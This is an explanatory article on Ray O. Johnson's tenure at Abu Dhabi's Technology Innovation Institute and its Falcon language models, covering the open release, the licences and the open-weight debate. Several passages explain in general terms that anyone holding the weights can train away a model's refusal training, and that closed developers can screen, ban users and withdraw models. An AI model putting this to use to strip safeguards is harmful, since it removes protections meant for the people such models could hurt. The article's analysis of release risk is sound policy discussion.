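# Ray O. Johnson on Falcon, Open-Source AI and the UAE's AI Strategy

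## Who is Ray O. Johnson, and what was the Technology Innovation Institute meant to do for the UAE?

Ray O. Johnson is an American electrical engineer and executive. From August 2021 to May 2024, he was the first chief executive of the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), an applied research institute funded by the government of Abu Dhabi. Abu Dhabi is the capital and largest emirate of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). During Johnson's term, TII built a series of large language models called Falcon and put them online for anyone to download, while OpenAI and Google kept their strongest models on their own servers. Johnson publicly defended the open release.

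The record of Johnson's views on AI consists of only one essay, a few interviews and some quotations in press releases. Other people at TII and in the Abu Dhabi government also spoke about Falcon, but their statements are not evidence of what he thought.

### From the US Air Force to Abu Dhabi

Johnson spent 21 years in the US Air Force, according to his biography from Boom Supersonic, an American aircraft company. He has a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from Oklahoma State University, and a master's and a doctorate in the same subject from the Air Force Institute of Technology. According to Rigetti Computing, a quantum computing company on whose board he sits, he worked at the defence contractor SAIC from 1996 to 2005, spent a year as chief operating officer of Modern Technology Solutions, and was chief technology officer of Lockheed Martin, the arms and aerospace manufacturer,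 from July 2006 to February 2015.

Johnson's job at Lockheed Martin was largely managerial. He oversaw engineering, production, supply chains and programme management, which according to the ARCS Foundation involved more than 72,000 people on more than 4,000 programmes. In June 2015 he joined Bessemer Venture Partners, an American venture capital firm, where he became an operating partner in 2020. He still holds that post, and since leaving TII he has also advised the president of Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi.

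Johnson had managed large technical organisations and worked in defence before TII hired him. He was not a machine learning researcher, and *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023), the main technical account of the models, does not list him among its fourteen authors.

### ATRC, its three arms and the question of who decided

TII is part of the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), which Abu Dhabi set up in 2020. *About ATRC* says the council defines the emirate's research strategy, directs its research funding and drives policy and regulation. It works through three subsidiaries. In a notice seeking foreign partners, the Advanced Technology Research Council (2025) described ASPIRE as the business development arm, which looks for possible uses in the market, and TII as the applied research arm, which develops solutions for specific uses.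 The council launched the third, VentureOne, in January 2022 to make money from the intellectual property that TII's centres and others produce (Advanced Technology Research Council, 2022).

Johnson ran two of the three, TII and ASPIRE. The Delphi Economic Forum described him as chief executive of both, as did the GFCC, an international federation of competitiveness councils, in 2022. He therefore ran both the laboratory and the organization that found problems for it to work on.

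AI was not an obvious priority when Johnson arrived. When the Technology Innovation Institute announced his appointment in August 2021, it listed seven research centres, in fields such as quantum technology, cryptography and directed energy, and none had AI in its name. It had just over 375 researchers, scientists and engineers. By the time he left, the Technology Innovation Institute (2024) counted more than 1,100 scientists and researchers and ten centres, one of them for AI and digital science.

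Faisal Al Bannai, ATRC's secretary general, ranked above Johnson. TII announced that Johnson would shape its strategic direction and carry out its growth plans. In the same announcement, Al Bannai described a more operational role, in which Johnson would enlarge the research team, make sure existing workstreams met their objectives, and use his contacts to extend TII's reach. Al Bannai also spoke for ATRC when Najwa Aaraj, a cryptographer who had led two of TII's centres, replaced Johnson on 21 May 2024, the day of the Seoul announcement on AI safety.

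Formally, ATRC set priorities and Johnson ran the institute within them. It is much less clear who decided to build Falcon and who approved giving it away. The Technology Innovation Institute's official biography, *Dr. Ray O. Johnson*, lists Falcon among the milestones of his tenure, but that establishes little beyond the timing. Ebtesam Almazrouei, who directed a unit in the AI centre, was the project lead for language models. Johnson was the executive answerable for Falcon and one of its public advocates, but calling him its originator would be a guess.

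### Weights, and two meanings of "open"

A large language model is a program that predicts text. During training, it processes a very large body of writing and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. When a prediction is off, the training procedure slightly adjusts billions of numbers in the model, called weights, to improve later predictions. To write a reply, the trained model predicts one token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

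A model's size usually means its number of parameters, here called weights. Falcon-40B has about 40 billion. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's permission, train it further on private data, or train away the restraints the developer built in. A company that keeps the weights and sells access over the internet can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. It can no longer do either once the weights are public, because it cannot recall the copies.

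An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whatever conditions the licence sets. Open source is a stricter term, meaning that the licence lets anyone use, study, change and share the work for any purpose. A downloadable model whose licence forbids using it in a competing commercial service, for example, is open-weight but not open source. The Falcon models include both kinds. TII released the 7B and 40B models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and the 180B model under its own, more restrictive licence.

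Permission to use a model is also of little value without a machine that can run it. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) put the memory requirement at 15 gigabytes for Falcon-7B and at least 320 gigabytes for Falcon-180B, and argued that the larger figure undercuts a main advantage of open models, the ability to run them on ordinary hardware. Almazrouei and her co-authors similarly reported that the smallest model could run on a consumer Apple chip, while the largest typically needed eight data-centre processors. Most individuals could therefore use Falcon-180B only on somebody else's computers.

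### The Falcon models of 2023 and 2024

Work on the software and data for Falcon began in August 2022, a year after Johnson's arrival, and training began that December. The Technology Innovation Institute (2023) announced the first model, with 40 billion parameters, on 15 March 2023. In the announcement, the institute called Falcon "proprietary" and recommended it to companies and governments that wanted to keep their data on their own premises, but it later released the model openly.

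| Model | Date | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | Announced March 2023 | 40 billion | 1 trillion tokens |
| Falcon-7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 1.5 trillion tokens |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion tokens |

In May 2024 TII released Falcon 2, which has 11 billion parameters and was trained on more than five trillion tokens of text. It followed with Falcon Mamba, with 7 billion parameters, in August and Falcon 3, in sizes from 1 to 10 billion parameters, in December. Of these, only Falcon 2 came out under Johnson. TII has since continued the series, launching three more models in October 2026, including Falcon Emirati, according to *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026), a report in the UAE daily Al Bayan.

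The training text for the 2023 models came mostly from the web. Almazrouei and colleagues tested small models of one and three billion parameters and found that web text alone could do better than curated collections if they filtered it strictly and removed duplicates. Many developers had believed that a strong model also needed hand-picked sources such as books and scientific papers. The researchers' filtered collection, RefinedWeb, came to about five trillion tokens, enough to train the largest Falcon without repeating any text. They published an extract of 600 billion tokens along with the models.

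During 2023, TII moved from Falcon-40B to Falcon-180B, which took about fifteen times as much computing to train and used up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 processors. TII rented these through Amazon's cloud service, which qualifies the claim in its March announcement that Falcon advanced the UAE's "sovereign capabilities". The UAE could run the model without a foreign supplier's consent, but it had trained the model on an American company's machines.

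### What Johnson said Falcon and TII were for

In the press release announcing the first Falcon model, Johnson called 2023 "the year of AI", promised a large increase in capabilities by the end of the year, and said that TII would "give this region its own AI success stories", in line with the UAE's national AI strategy. TII kept the promise about capabilities by releasing Falcon-180B within six months. Almazrouei made the more sweeping claim in the same press release that the UAE would continue to lead the way in the knowledge economy.

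He explained the economic reasoning at more length in an interview, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Science, Research and Deep Tech are Leading the Wave of Innovation*. The interview is undated, but Johnson mentions Falcon-180B and the approaching COP28 climate conference, which suggests autumn 2023. He argued that productivity depends on research, often done decades earlier, and gave the example of mobile phone location services, which go back to the work of space scientists in the 1950s. The UAE had been diversifying its economy for over twenty years, he said, and the creation of ATRC in 2020 made advanced technology a key part of that effort. The new institutions drew experts from abroad and gave Emirati scientists and engineers research careers at home. All this, he said, "boosts the UAE's credibility as a global R&D hub".

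The satellite example supports the first step but casts doubt on a later one. If research takes decades to pay off, an institute founded in 2020 could hardly have shown an economic return by 2023, yet Johnson said the country's commitment to a knowledge economy had "already paid off". He gave no figures for jobs, exports or revenue. Instead, he listed projects, including a cryptography library, a materials laboratory, a quantum computer under construction and Falcon.

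He had more evidence on talent. According to TII's biography of him, the institute had 1,153 staff of 81 nationalities, including 252 Emiratis. Emiratis thus made up 22 per cent of the staff, compared with roughly a tenth of the country's population. The institute clearly recruited abroad, but the figures do not show how many of its Emirati staff did research.

Johnson also oversold Falcon-180B. In the interview he called it "the world's most powerful AI model", but TII's own researchers ranked it among the best three, with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 Large, and wrote that it came close to PaLM-2 Large. Johnson was promoting his institute's work as its chief executive, so his broader claims about the UAE also need checking.

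He made a related case in a talk at the magazine's NextTech Summit in Dubai on 20 September 2023. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East covered it in two articles, *Is the Middle East ready for the AI Revolution?* and *Is the Middle East Ready to Leverage Emerging Advanced Technologies?* Johnson described ATRC as a path "from ideas to commercialization". Its institutes would build a proof of concept for a sector such as transport, energy or health, then look for commercial partners. He wanted other countries to bring their technology to the UAE and set up operations there. He also said role models such as the Emirati astronaut Sultan Al Neyadi could draw young people into science.

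TII was the summit's presenting partner, in effect a sponsor. The two articles are good evidence of what Johnson said, but nobody in them challenges it. They quote him on ATRC and national development but not on Falcon, although TII had released its largest model that same month.

### Was the UAE a credible research hub?

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, ranks economies each year in its Global Innovation Index. The UAE came 30th of 139 in 2025, its best rank to date according to WIPO's *GII 2025 results* (2025). That gives Johnson's claim some support, though the category ranks are more informative than the overall rank. In WIPO's profile of the country, the UAE ranks 7th for institutions, 9th for infrastructure and 17th for human capital and research, but 57th for knowledge and technology outputs, a category that includes patents, scientific articles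 and high-technology exports.

The UAE was thus much better at assembling the resources for research than at producing results, which were middling. The index measures the whole economy, of which TII is a small part, and patents and exports lag behind spending by years, so a young research system will tend to look worse on outputs than it will later. Even so, in 2025 the country was still well short of the "well-oiled R&D machine" that Johnson had described in the interview two years earlier as already in place.

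The evidence on AI specifically is more favourable, though less precise. Middle East AI News' *UAE, Saudi Arabia leadership highlighted in Stanford AI Index* reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index placed the UAE above far larger economies on adoption, talent, workplace use, skills and private investment. Adoption and workplace use have little bearing on Johnson's claim, because a country can use AI heavily without inventing any of it. Talent matters more, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) names Switzerland and Singapore as the leaders in AI researchers and developers per head. Entrepreneur Middle East's *UAE Ranked Among World's Top AI Hubs in New Stanford Index* reported that the index also commended TII's applied research, citing Falcon.

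The case for calling the UAE a hub rests on more than praise for TII, because TII was not the only group in Abu Dhabi building language models. In August 2023 Inception, part of the Abu Dhabi technology company G42, released Jais, an Arabic and English model developed with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the American chip company Cerebras. Jais was also free to download.

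## Why did Johnson want Falcon released openly?

Johnson gave three reasons for releasing Falcon openly. He said that openness makes AI more transparent and accountable, that outsiders would refine the models and build ethics into them, and that free access would help innovation and economic growth. He made each point in a sentence or two, in statements spread over nine months.

The decision to release Falcon openly may not have been Johnson's. TIME's *Faisal Al Bannai* (2024), a profile of ATRC's secretary general, credits Al Bannai with deciding to put the models online for free. TIME had interviewed Al Bannai, so this may be his own account, but it is consistent with his rank above Johnson.

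### What Johnson said, and when

In TII's March 2023 press release announcing Falcon, Johnson spoke about the year ahead and the region's ambitions but did not mention openness (Zawya, 2023). In late May, TII put Falcon-40B online for research and commercial use. It also invited proposals for using the model and promised computing power for the best ones.

Johnson's comment in May was about that second offer. In a notice from the Abu Dhabi Media Office, he called computing power "the new fuel that drives technological innovation" and said that supplying it to developers would be "game-changing". In the same notice TII, as an institution, argued that published weights promote transparency and accountability. Warner's *Abu Dhabi's TII makes large language model Falcon open source* reports that Almazrouei repeated this argument in an interview with The National, a UAE newspaper.

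The first statement on openness under Johnson's own name is *Innovating toward a responsible AI future*, an undated essay on the blog pages of The Times of Israel. In it he wrote that TII had launched the open-source Falcon-40B "just last month", which puts the essay in June 2023. Most of it praises Israel's approach to AI policy and invites Israeli researchers to use Falcon. Only two sentences argue for openness, and both come almost word for word from a TII press release of 31 May, which AIwire reprinted as *Technology Innovation Institute’s Falcon 40B Spearheads Open-Source AI Movement, Removes Royalty Barriers* (2023). TII wrote that it "aims to cultivate" an ecosystem of collaboration, and Johnson changed "aims to" to "seeks to". The next sentence in both texts begins "The move promotes transparency". In the press release, "the move" was TII's decision to drop royalties on Falcon-40B,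 but the essay doesn't mention that decision, so the phrase there refers to nothing in particular. The essay therefore shows that Johnson put his name to the institute's position, but it reveals little about his own reasoning.

He said more in his autumn 2023 interview with MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The magazine's listing, *AI and Machine Learning*, has the interview above the reports from the NextTech Summit of 20 September. If the newest articles come first, as is usual, the interview appeared between the summit and the opening of COP28 on 30 November.

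Johnson said TII would "encourage transparency and accountability in AI development" by open-sourcing its models. He described the release as an invitation to the global community to help refine the technology, "ensuring that ethical considerations are embedded in its evolution and usage". He also said Falcon could "open doors to economic growth and entrepreneurship".

Johnson made the last of the four statements on 13 February 2024, when TII launched the Falcon Foundation, a non-profit to support open-source generative AI, at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. TII committed $300 million to the foundation. In the announcement, Johnson said that TII was setting "new standards for openness" and encouraged other supporters of open source to join (Technology Innovation Institute, 2024).

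### Transparency and accountability

Published weights make a model easier to examine. A researcher who downloads Falcon-40B can give it any number of prompts, see the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and record the values it computes along the way. Other researchers can repeat the test on an identical copy. A company that sells access to a closed model usually shows only the reply, and it can change the model between tests or close the tester's account.

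TIME reported in 2024 that the UAE was introducing a version of Falcon in its health system, so a hospital might want to know whether Falcon gives different advice to patients of different nationalities. The hospital could run thousands of paired questions, identical except for the nationality, and count the differences in the answers. If it found a bias, it could not trace the source from the weights, because nobody can recover the full training text from them.

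TII published some of that text, a 600-billion-token extract from RefinedWeb. The release was unusually generous for the time, and TII's *Inside Falcon* credits the institute with publishing training data and methods. Falcon-180B, however, was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, about six times as many. Outsiders could learn how TII filtered the web and inspect a large sample, but they could not check everything that went into the model.

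Accountability also requires somebody with the power to demand an answer. TII reports to ATRC and through it to the government of Abu Dhabi. A user in Brazil who finds a serious flaw in Falcon can only publish it and hope that TII is embarrassed into responding. That may well work, since TII cared about its reputation, but it is a weaker check than Johnson's word suggests. The foundation was supposed to help by setting up "transparent governance models" and shared decision-making among contributors. TII did not say in its announcement who would sit on the foundation's board, or whether contributors could overrule the institute that was paying for it.

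### Improvement by outsiders

Johnson's second claim draws on how ordinary open-source software improves. A volunteer finds a fault and sends in a correction, the project's maintainers check it, and users receive it in the next update.

An outsider who wants to improve Falcon usually fine-tunes it, which means training a copy further on chosen examples, such as careful answers to medical questions. This changes the weights of that copy. The outsider can put the new version online, where anyone who hears of it can switch to it, and TII can learn from it and do something similar in its next model. But nobody can easily merge a thousand people's fine-tuned copies into one better Falcon, and an improvement does not reach the copies that other people have already downloaded.

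*Newly launched Falcon Foundation wants to boost the development of open-source AI*, from GFCC, a federation that includes TII, put downloads of the Falcon series at more than 43 million by the first quarter of 2024. One user may account for many downloads, but the figure gives an idea of how many copies TII would have had to track down to correct a fault everywhere.

"Ensuring" was too strong a word, because people who fine-tune their own versions of an openly released model can leave out ethical safeguards as easily as they can build them in.

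The claim also assumes that outsiders will stay interested. In Technology Innovation Institute's article *The UAE is giving away its advanced AI*, a commentator named Pugh-Jones warns that support for an open project "can shift quickly when something newer or better emerges", which makes it harder to rely on for critical work. According to GFCC, the foundation recruits professors around the world as "ambassadors" and gives them computing resources and money for research with Falcon. It also brings organisations together in a consortium to work on particular problems. One early project, with universities in the United States, Canada and China, was to use Falcon in DNA sequencing and in predicting health risks. Grants give researchers a reason to keep working on a model after others lose interest, at least while the grants last.

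### Innovation and growth

The economic claim is the simplest to explain. If a small company can download a capable model for free, it does not have to spend millions training one or pay a supplier for every query. It can also adapt the model to its own trade and keep customers' data on its own machines. In its May 2023 press release, reported by AIwire, TII listed faster project starts and easier licence management among the benefits.

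The company still needs hardware, and a good deal of it for the largest Falcon, so free weights remove only one of the costs. Johnson seems to have understood this better than one would guess from the slogans about democratising AI. His May 2023 remark about computing power concerned this obstacle, and both the call for proposals and the foundation offered to pay for some of that computing power. But this funding was available only to selected projects, and the millions of other downloads came without a subsidy.

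Skills and institutions matter as well. The United Nations University argues that open-source AI could narrow the gap between those who develop AI and those who only use it, but that institutions often have more effect than inventions. A country with few engineers and unreliable electricity gains less from a free model than one with many engineers and reliable electricity. Johnson offered no evidence of growth from Falcon, such as new firms or jobs. Download counts are not evidence of growth either, because many people try a model briefly and then delete it.

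Hakim Hacid, then acting head of Falcon research at TII, told Analytics India Magazine that "you need a lot of funding to sustain open source" and that not everyone would manage it. He cited the French company Mistral as a developer that had started out open and then stopped. TII could continue because the government of Abu Dhabi paid for the work. TII also had a commercial plan. ATRC and VentureOne founded the company AI71, which sells services built on Falcon, including tools that give customers control over their data. The free model was partly a way to find customers for paid products, as it is for many open-source companies.

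### Al Bannai's reason: credibility and talent

Johnson's three reasons explain why developers elsewhere might welcome Falcon, but not fully why Abu Dhabi would pay for it. Al Bannai gave TIME a more direct answer. He reasoned that if the models were as good as internal tests showed, releasing them would bolster the UAE's credibility and attract talent. According to an earlier TIME article, carried by the magazine service Readly (2024), he expected the gain in reputation to be all the return the government needed.

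There is better evidence that Falcon's open release built the UAE's reputation in AI than there is for any of Johnson's claims. Al Bannai told TIME (2024) that before Falcon, "we were not on the map". Philipp Schmid, a researcher at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, told the magazine that the UAE had not been well known for training models and that "by more or less the next day" people in the field knew it could. A closed model could not have had this effect so quickly, because outsiders would have had to take TII's word for its quality.

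Johnson could have been sincere despite Al Bannai's motive, since a government can want prestige and also believe that open models are good for the world. Johnson spoke of the UAE's credibility in the same interview in which he defended openness. But a government seeking prestige needs a strong model on the day of release, whereas transparency and outside improvement require years of documentation and upkeep. If these goals had competed for money, Al Bannai's reasoning suggests that prestige would have come first.

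He was also clear that openness had limits. In the same TIME profile, he said that "the real jewel is in the private data" and that the UAE's advantage lay partly in its willingness to use such data, including hospital records, to train future proprietary models for governments and companies.

Al Bannai made another argument, about power, that is missing from Johnson's four statements. When TII released Falcon-180B, he told Gulf Business that people's privacy and AI's effect on humanity "should not be controlled by a select few". A country that runs its hospitals and ministries on another country's AI service can lose that service overnight, but it can keep using a model that runs on its own computers.

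### The objection: weights cannot be taken back

The main argument against releasing weights was already familiar when Falcon came out. Warner reported that Google and OpenAI kept their models closed and said they feared people would manipulate the models to spread misinformation or other dangerous content. Both companies also had a commercial reason to do so, but that doesn't make their concern wrong.

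A company with a closed model can train it to refuse certain requests, screen what users type and what the model writes back, ban abusive customers, and withdraw the model if it turns out to be more dangerous than expected. When a developer publishes the weights, only the refusal training goes with them. Because that training is stored in the weights, anyone who has the file can change it by training the model further, which generally takes far less computing than the original training. The developer cannot recall the copies if it later regrets the release.

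Supporters of open release accept much of this. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *How China’s AI Breakthrough Could Make Technology More Democratic* argues for wider access but grants that it could make cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns easier. Supporters usually reply that the right measure is added risk rather than total harm. Added risk is the harm someone could do with an open model beyond what they could already do with a search engine, a textbook or another model. Withholding a model protects nobody if five similar ones are already online.

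This is a good reply in Falcon's case. Epoch AI, a research group, combines models' results on many tests into a single capability score. Epoch AI's *Falcon-180B* lists the model's score as 107, which put it sixth of the 23 models the group tracked at the time of release. An open-weight model that Stability AI had released seven weeks earlier scores 110. By this measure, anyone looking for a capable model to misuse already had one at least as good. The score does not measure danger directly, and a model can be unusually good at something harmful while being average overall. But the score gives no reason to think that Falcon-180B added much to the risk, and the model certainly adds little now, when it ranks 213th of 248 and the best model scores 173.

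The reply doesn't fit well with TII's publicity. Johnson called Falcon-180B the most powerful AI model in the world, and if that had been true, comparing it with existing tools would have offered little reassurance.

It also has a weakness that grows with each generation of models. Every developer can say that its model goes only slightly further than the last release, and these small steps add up to a change that nobody would have accepted all at once. A developer whose model is well ahead of all others has no earlier release to point to. The developer has to judge the risk before publication, including what the model could do after retraining, because it cannot correct a mistake afterwards.

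Events in 2026 gave both sides of the dispute new arguments. In April, Anthropic, an American AI company, limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, according to Epoch AI's June 2026 review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* Anthropic could limit access only because it had not released the model's weights. In June, the US government forced the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, Lawfare reported in October 2026. According to a 2026 commentary in Fortune, the suspension of Mythos had "unnerved governments and companies around the world" by showing that one government could cut off technology that others used. The commentary cited Canada, whose national AI strategy prioritizes open-source development, and similar moves by the European Union.

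Both camps can therefore cite the fact that nobody can switch off an open-weight model. It reassures a health ministry in a middle-sized country, but it alarms anyone who thinks the model could help attack that ministry's computers. For Falcon, the reassurance clearly outweighed the risk of such attacks. The argument from added risk supports release much less for a model with the hacking ability that worried Anthropic, and a government's wish for independence does not reduce the danger.

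### Did Johnson or TII answer it?

Johnson did not answer this objection in any of the four statements. He told MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that there would be opportunities for misuse whatever the rules, but he was speaking about AI regulation in general and did not connect the point to published weights. His claim that the global community would embed ethics in AI comes closest to an answer, but it covers only people who want a safer model, not the people the objection is about.

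In the undated article on the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) site, Hacid said that safety still mattered when a model was free. TII described how it trains its models on human feedback, removes harmful content and works with international AI safety organisations. After release, a user can train away the good behaviour a model learned from human feedback, because that behaviour is stored in the weights. If TII removes harmful material from the training text, the protection should last longer, because a user would have to find that material and teach it to the model.

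TII had a chance to address the objection properly at its first Open Source AI Summit, held in Abu Dhabi on 26 and 27 November 2024, six months after Johnson left. More than 300 people came, including researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind. Al Bannai presented openness as a choice about control. With a closed model, he said in Business Wire's *Abu Dhabi’s Technology Innovation Institute Inaugurates Open-Source AI Summit with Critical Discussions*, a company controls everything, "including the data you give it", whereas an open model "grows within the community". He was repeating his argument from 2023, and he did not mention misuse. His description of open models was also somewhat generous to Falcon, since TII had trained the models itself and the community had only built on them.

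Others at the summit were more cautious. Philip Torr, an Oxford professor, discussed possible drawbacks and regulation before concluding that the benefits of open-source AI outweigh its risks in the long term. Hacid said open source was the way forward but "far from simple", with unresolved questions about control, policy, computing power and hardware.

Safety was on the programme, but TII's published account does not include the participants' views on it. In the Abu Dhabi Media Office's closing report, Najwa Aaraj, Johnson's successor, praised the meeting for putting "equity and safety at its core". She had made nearly the same statement, in the present tense, four weeks before the meeting in Technology Innovation Institute's *TII to Host Inaugural Open-Source AI Summit Convening Leading Global AI Scientists* (2024).

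## How open were Falcon's licences?

TII presented Falcon-40B as open source in late May 2023, but its licence did not qualify as open source until 31 May. The licence for Falcon-180B, the largest model, has never qualified. Between May 2023 and December 2024, TII wrote five licences for Falcon models, all adapted from Apache 2.0, and released some models under the unmodified Apache 2.0. Anyone could download the weights of all these models, but the licences differed in who had to ask permission, who had to pay, and what people could use the models for.

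### A royalty on commercial use

In the first licence, the Falcon LLM License, TII (2023) warned readers that the terms differed from those of other "open source" licences they might have seen. Research and personal use were free. Anyone who expected to earn any revenue from the model had to write to TII for permission. If TII agreed, the royalty was 10 per cent unless it specified another rate. Each year, the business had to report all the revenue it earned from Falcon, directly or indirectly. If the total exceeded $1 million, it had 30 days to pay the royalty.

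The royalty was 10 per cent of the revenue above $1 million. A firm that earned $3 million in a year from a customer-service program built on Falcon would owe 10 per cent of $2 million, or $200,000, which is about 6.7 per cent of the $3 million. A firm that passed the threshold by one dollar would owe ten cents under TII's formula, whereas it would have owed about $100,000 if the rate had applied to the full amount.

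But TII charged the royalty on revenue, whether or not the firm made a profit. If the firm with $3 million in revenue had a 5 per cent profit margin, it would have made $150,000 before the royalty and lost $50,000 after it.

*Falcon Ascends*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the royalty as a fee for users earning more than $1 million. That understates the restriction, because small firms that owed nothing still needed TII's consent for commercial use. TII promised not to unreasonably withhold approval for changes to the wording of its required credit line, but it made no such promise about commercial use.

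Users who made no money still had to release any fine-tuned version of Falcon they published under the same licence and make the source available, which by TII's definition included the training data. TII exempted Falcon itself from this rule. It also counted any model trained on Falcon's output as a derivative work, so a developer who used Falcon's answers to train an unrelated model came under the same terms, including the royalty.

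The Falcon-40B licence had no list of forbidden purposes. TII wanted control over who made money from the model, but it did not use the licence to prevent harmful uses.

### Falcon-40B under Apache 2.0

TII dropped the royalty on Falcon-40B and moved the model to Apache 2.0 on 31 May 2023. *UAE’s Falcon 40B, World’s Top-Ranked AI Model from Technology Innovation Institute*, TII's announcement, gave the reason as "global demand for inclusive access to AI" and said the change would strengthen the UAE's position as a world leader in the field. It quoted Almazrouei as saying that waiving royalties "promotes inclusive tech advancements for a cohesive society". It did not quote Johnson, whose June essay says only that the model is royalty-free.

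The change fits Al Bannai's view that the government needed no return from Falcon beyond a better reputation. A royalty on a new model with few commercial users would have brought in little money, and it gave developers a reason to choose another model. But TII did not make this argument itself.

Businesses gained the most. A firm could start selling a product the same day, without applying to TII, reporting its revenue or paying anything. Researchers could publish a fine-tuned version under their own terms and keep the training data private. Anyone passing the model on only had to include the licence, mark the files they had changed and keep existing notices. Apache 2.0 is also irrevocable, so TII could not bring the royalty back for copies of Falcon-40B that companies already had.

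TII also promoted access to patents as a benefit, though the first licence had already granted similar patent rights, free to everyone except commercial users. TII was wrong to claim that Apache 2.0 guarantees safe and secure open-source software. The licence deals with copyright and patents, sets no safety requirements, and supplies the software without a warranty.

### Four prohibitions for Falcon-180B

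For Falcon-180B, released in September 2023, TII went back to writing its own licence. The model was free to download and most businesses could use it without paying, but TII added an acceptable use policy and a restriction on hosting.

TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) is four lines long. Users agree not to use the model:

1. in any way that breaks an applicable law or regulation;
2. to exploit or harm minors or other living beings, or to try to;
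3. to produce or spread verifiably false information in order to harm others;
4. to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others.

The drafting is uneven. The rule on false information applies only if the information is verifiably false and the user intends harm, so someone selling fake cures could argue that they only wanted to make money. The rule against disparaging others is so broad that, read literally, it could cover a harsh restaurant review. "Living beings" would include the rats a pest-control company plans to kill, which TII almost certainly did not intend. The first rule probably matters most, but what it prohibits depends on where the user is. Political satire could comply with the policy in one country and violate it in another.

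TII can also change the policy. It defined the policy as the latest version on its website and told users to monitor the page. A company might spend a year building a product on Falcon-180B and then find that TII has added a fifth prohibition that covers it. The company's copyright licence is irrevocable, but its use of the model must still comply with the new policy. TII does not appear to have used this power, as its website still had the September 2023 text in July 2026.

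Anyone who passes on the model, or a version of it, must impose the same restrictions on the next user. The policy also covers the model's output, so a user cannot generate text with Falcon-180B and then use that text elsewhere for a forbidden purpose.

### Who could offer the model as a service

The other addition restricted companies that run a model for other people. Such a company usually offers an application programming interface (API), through which a customer's software sends text to the model and receives a reply. Many customers share the same copy of the model and typically pay by the amount of text processed. To offer this service with Falcon-180B or a fine-tuned version of it, a company had to apply to TII for permission and accept a separate licence.

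The restriction still allowed some commercial use. A software firm could build a contract-checking tool on Falcon-180B and charge lawyers a monthly fee for it, because the lawyers would have no direct access to the model. According to TII's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a cloud company could also rent machines to a customer that ran its own copy of the model. The cloud company needed permission only if it set up one copy and sold access to many customers.

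In the same answers, TII said the clause stopped hosting providers from "monetizing direct access" to shared copies. But the licence covers any shared service of this kind, so a university would also need permission to offer one free of charge to researchers elsewhere.

A shared service was the practical way for most people to use Falcon-180B, TII's largest model, because few small firms or research groups had the hardware to run it themselves. They could rent machines and run a private copy, but they would then pay for the machines even when nobody was using the model. A shared service spreads that cost over many customers, which made it the cheapest option for most users. TII gave everyone permission to use the model but kept control over shared services.

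The use policy, and the duty to pass it on, are meant to prevent harm. The hosting clause and the credit requirement protect commercial interests. Under the credit requirement, anyone making a public statement about a model built on Falcon-180B must say prominently that it uses TII's technology. TII could change the use policy for either purpose, because the licence doesn't limit the policy to preventing harm. For example, TII could forbid competition with AI71, ATRC's company for Falcon-based services.

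### Was Falcon-180B open source?

Falcon-180B was not open source by the usual definition, and TII was careful about the term at first. Its launch announcement, *Technology Innovation Institute Introduces World’s Most Powerful Open LLM* (2023), called Falcon-40B "open source" and Falcon-180B "open access". TII's website still made the distinction in November 2026, stating that the institute had decided to "open source or open access" all its Falcon models.

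Johnson spoke of open-sourcing TII's models in his autumn 2023 interview, after TII had released Falcon-180B. If he meant to include Falcon-180B, he was mistaken about its licence. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (DGE) explicitly made this mistake on a page that describes Falcon-180B as "open-source and royalty-free". A start-up that relied on that description might launch a shared Falcon service and then find that it had no licence to run one.

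In *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023), an opinion piece for the European think tank Open Future, Alek Tarkowski criticised TII for talking about open-sourcing while setting terms that break the open-source standard. He compared the release with that of Llama 2, which Meta had called open source although its licence restricted both use and competition. TII's label "open access" was not false, but Tarkowski objected that it was confusing because the phrase normally refers to academic articles that anyone can read for free.

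Both of TII's additions break the standard, but Tarkowski argued that they should be judged separately. He was sympathetic to use restrictions, which the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) project had popularised as a way to share models while managing some of the risk. A developer uneasy about publishing a model with no conditions might keep it closed if those were the only two choices. Many open-source supporters still reject such restrictions. Part of the value of open source is that users don't have to ask whether the developer approves of their project, and a rule as vague as TII's ban on disparagement makes them ask.

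Tarkowski's main complaint was about hosting. He observed that TII had trained Falcon-180B on Amazon's cloud and that Amazon was offering the model to its own customers, apparently without being bound by the hosting clause. He thought the clause could therefore be seen as protecting TII's relationship with Amazon and strengthening Amazon. This is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. The licence allows TII to make separate agreements with hosts, and Tarkowski acknowledged that there was no public information about the partnership. The clause could equally have protected TII's own plans to sell services based on Falcon. Either way, TII could decide which cloud companies were allowed to compete.

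He also thought the clause would probably not affect researchers and amateurs, who could run the model themselves. That would be true of the smallest Falcon, but it is too optimistic for Falcon-180B because of the hardware that model needs.

### Could TII enforce the policy?

Suppose someone rents a server, installs Falcon-180B and uses it to write hundreds of false stories accusing a doctor of killing patients. This breaks at least two of the four rules. To enforce them, TII would have to find the stories, show that Falcon wrote them, identify the person responsible and sue them, all without any record of what the user typed or what the model wrote. TII did not specify in the licence which country's law applies, how to report a violation or what the penalty would be.

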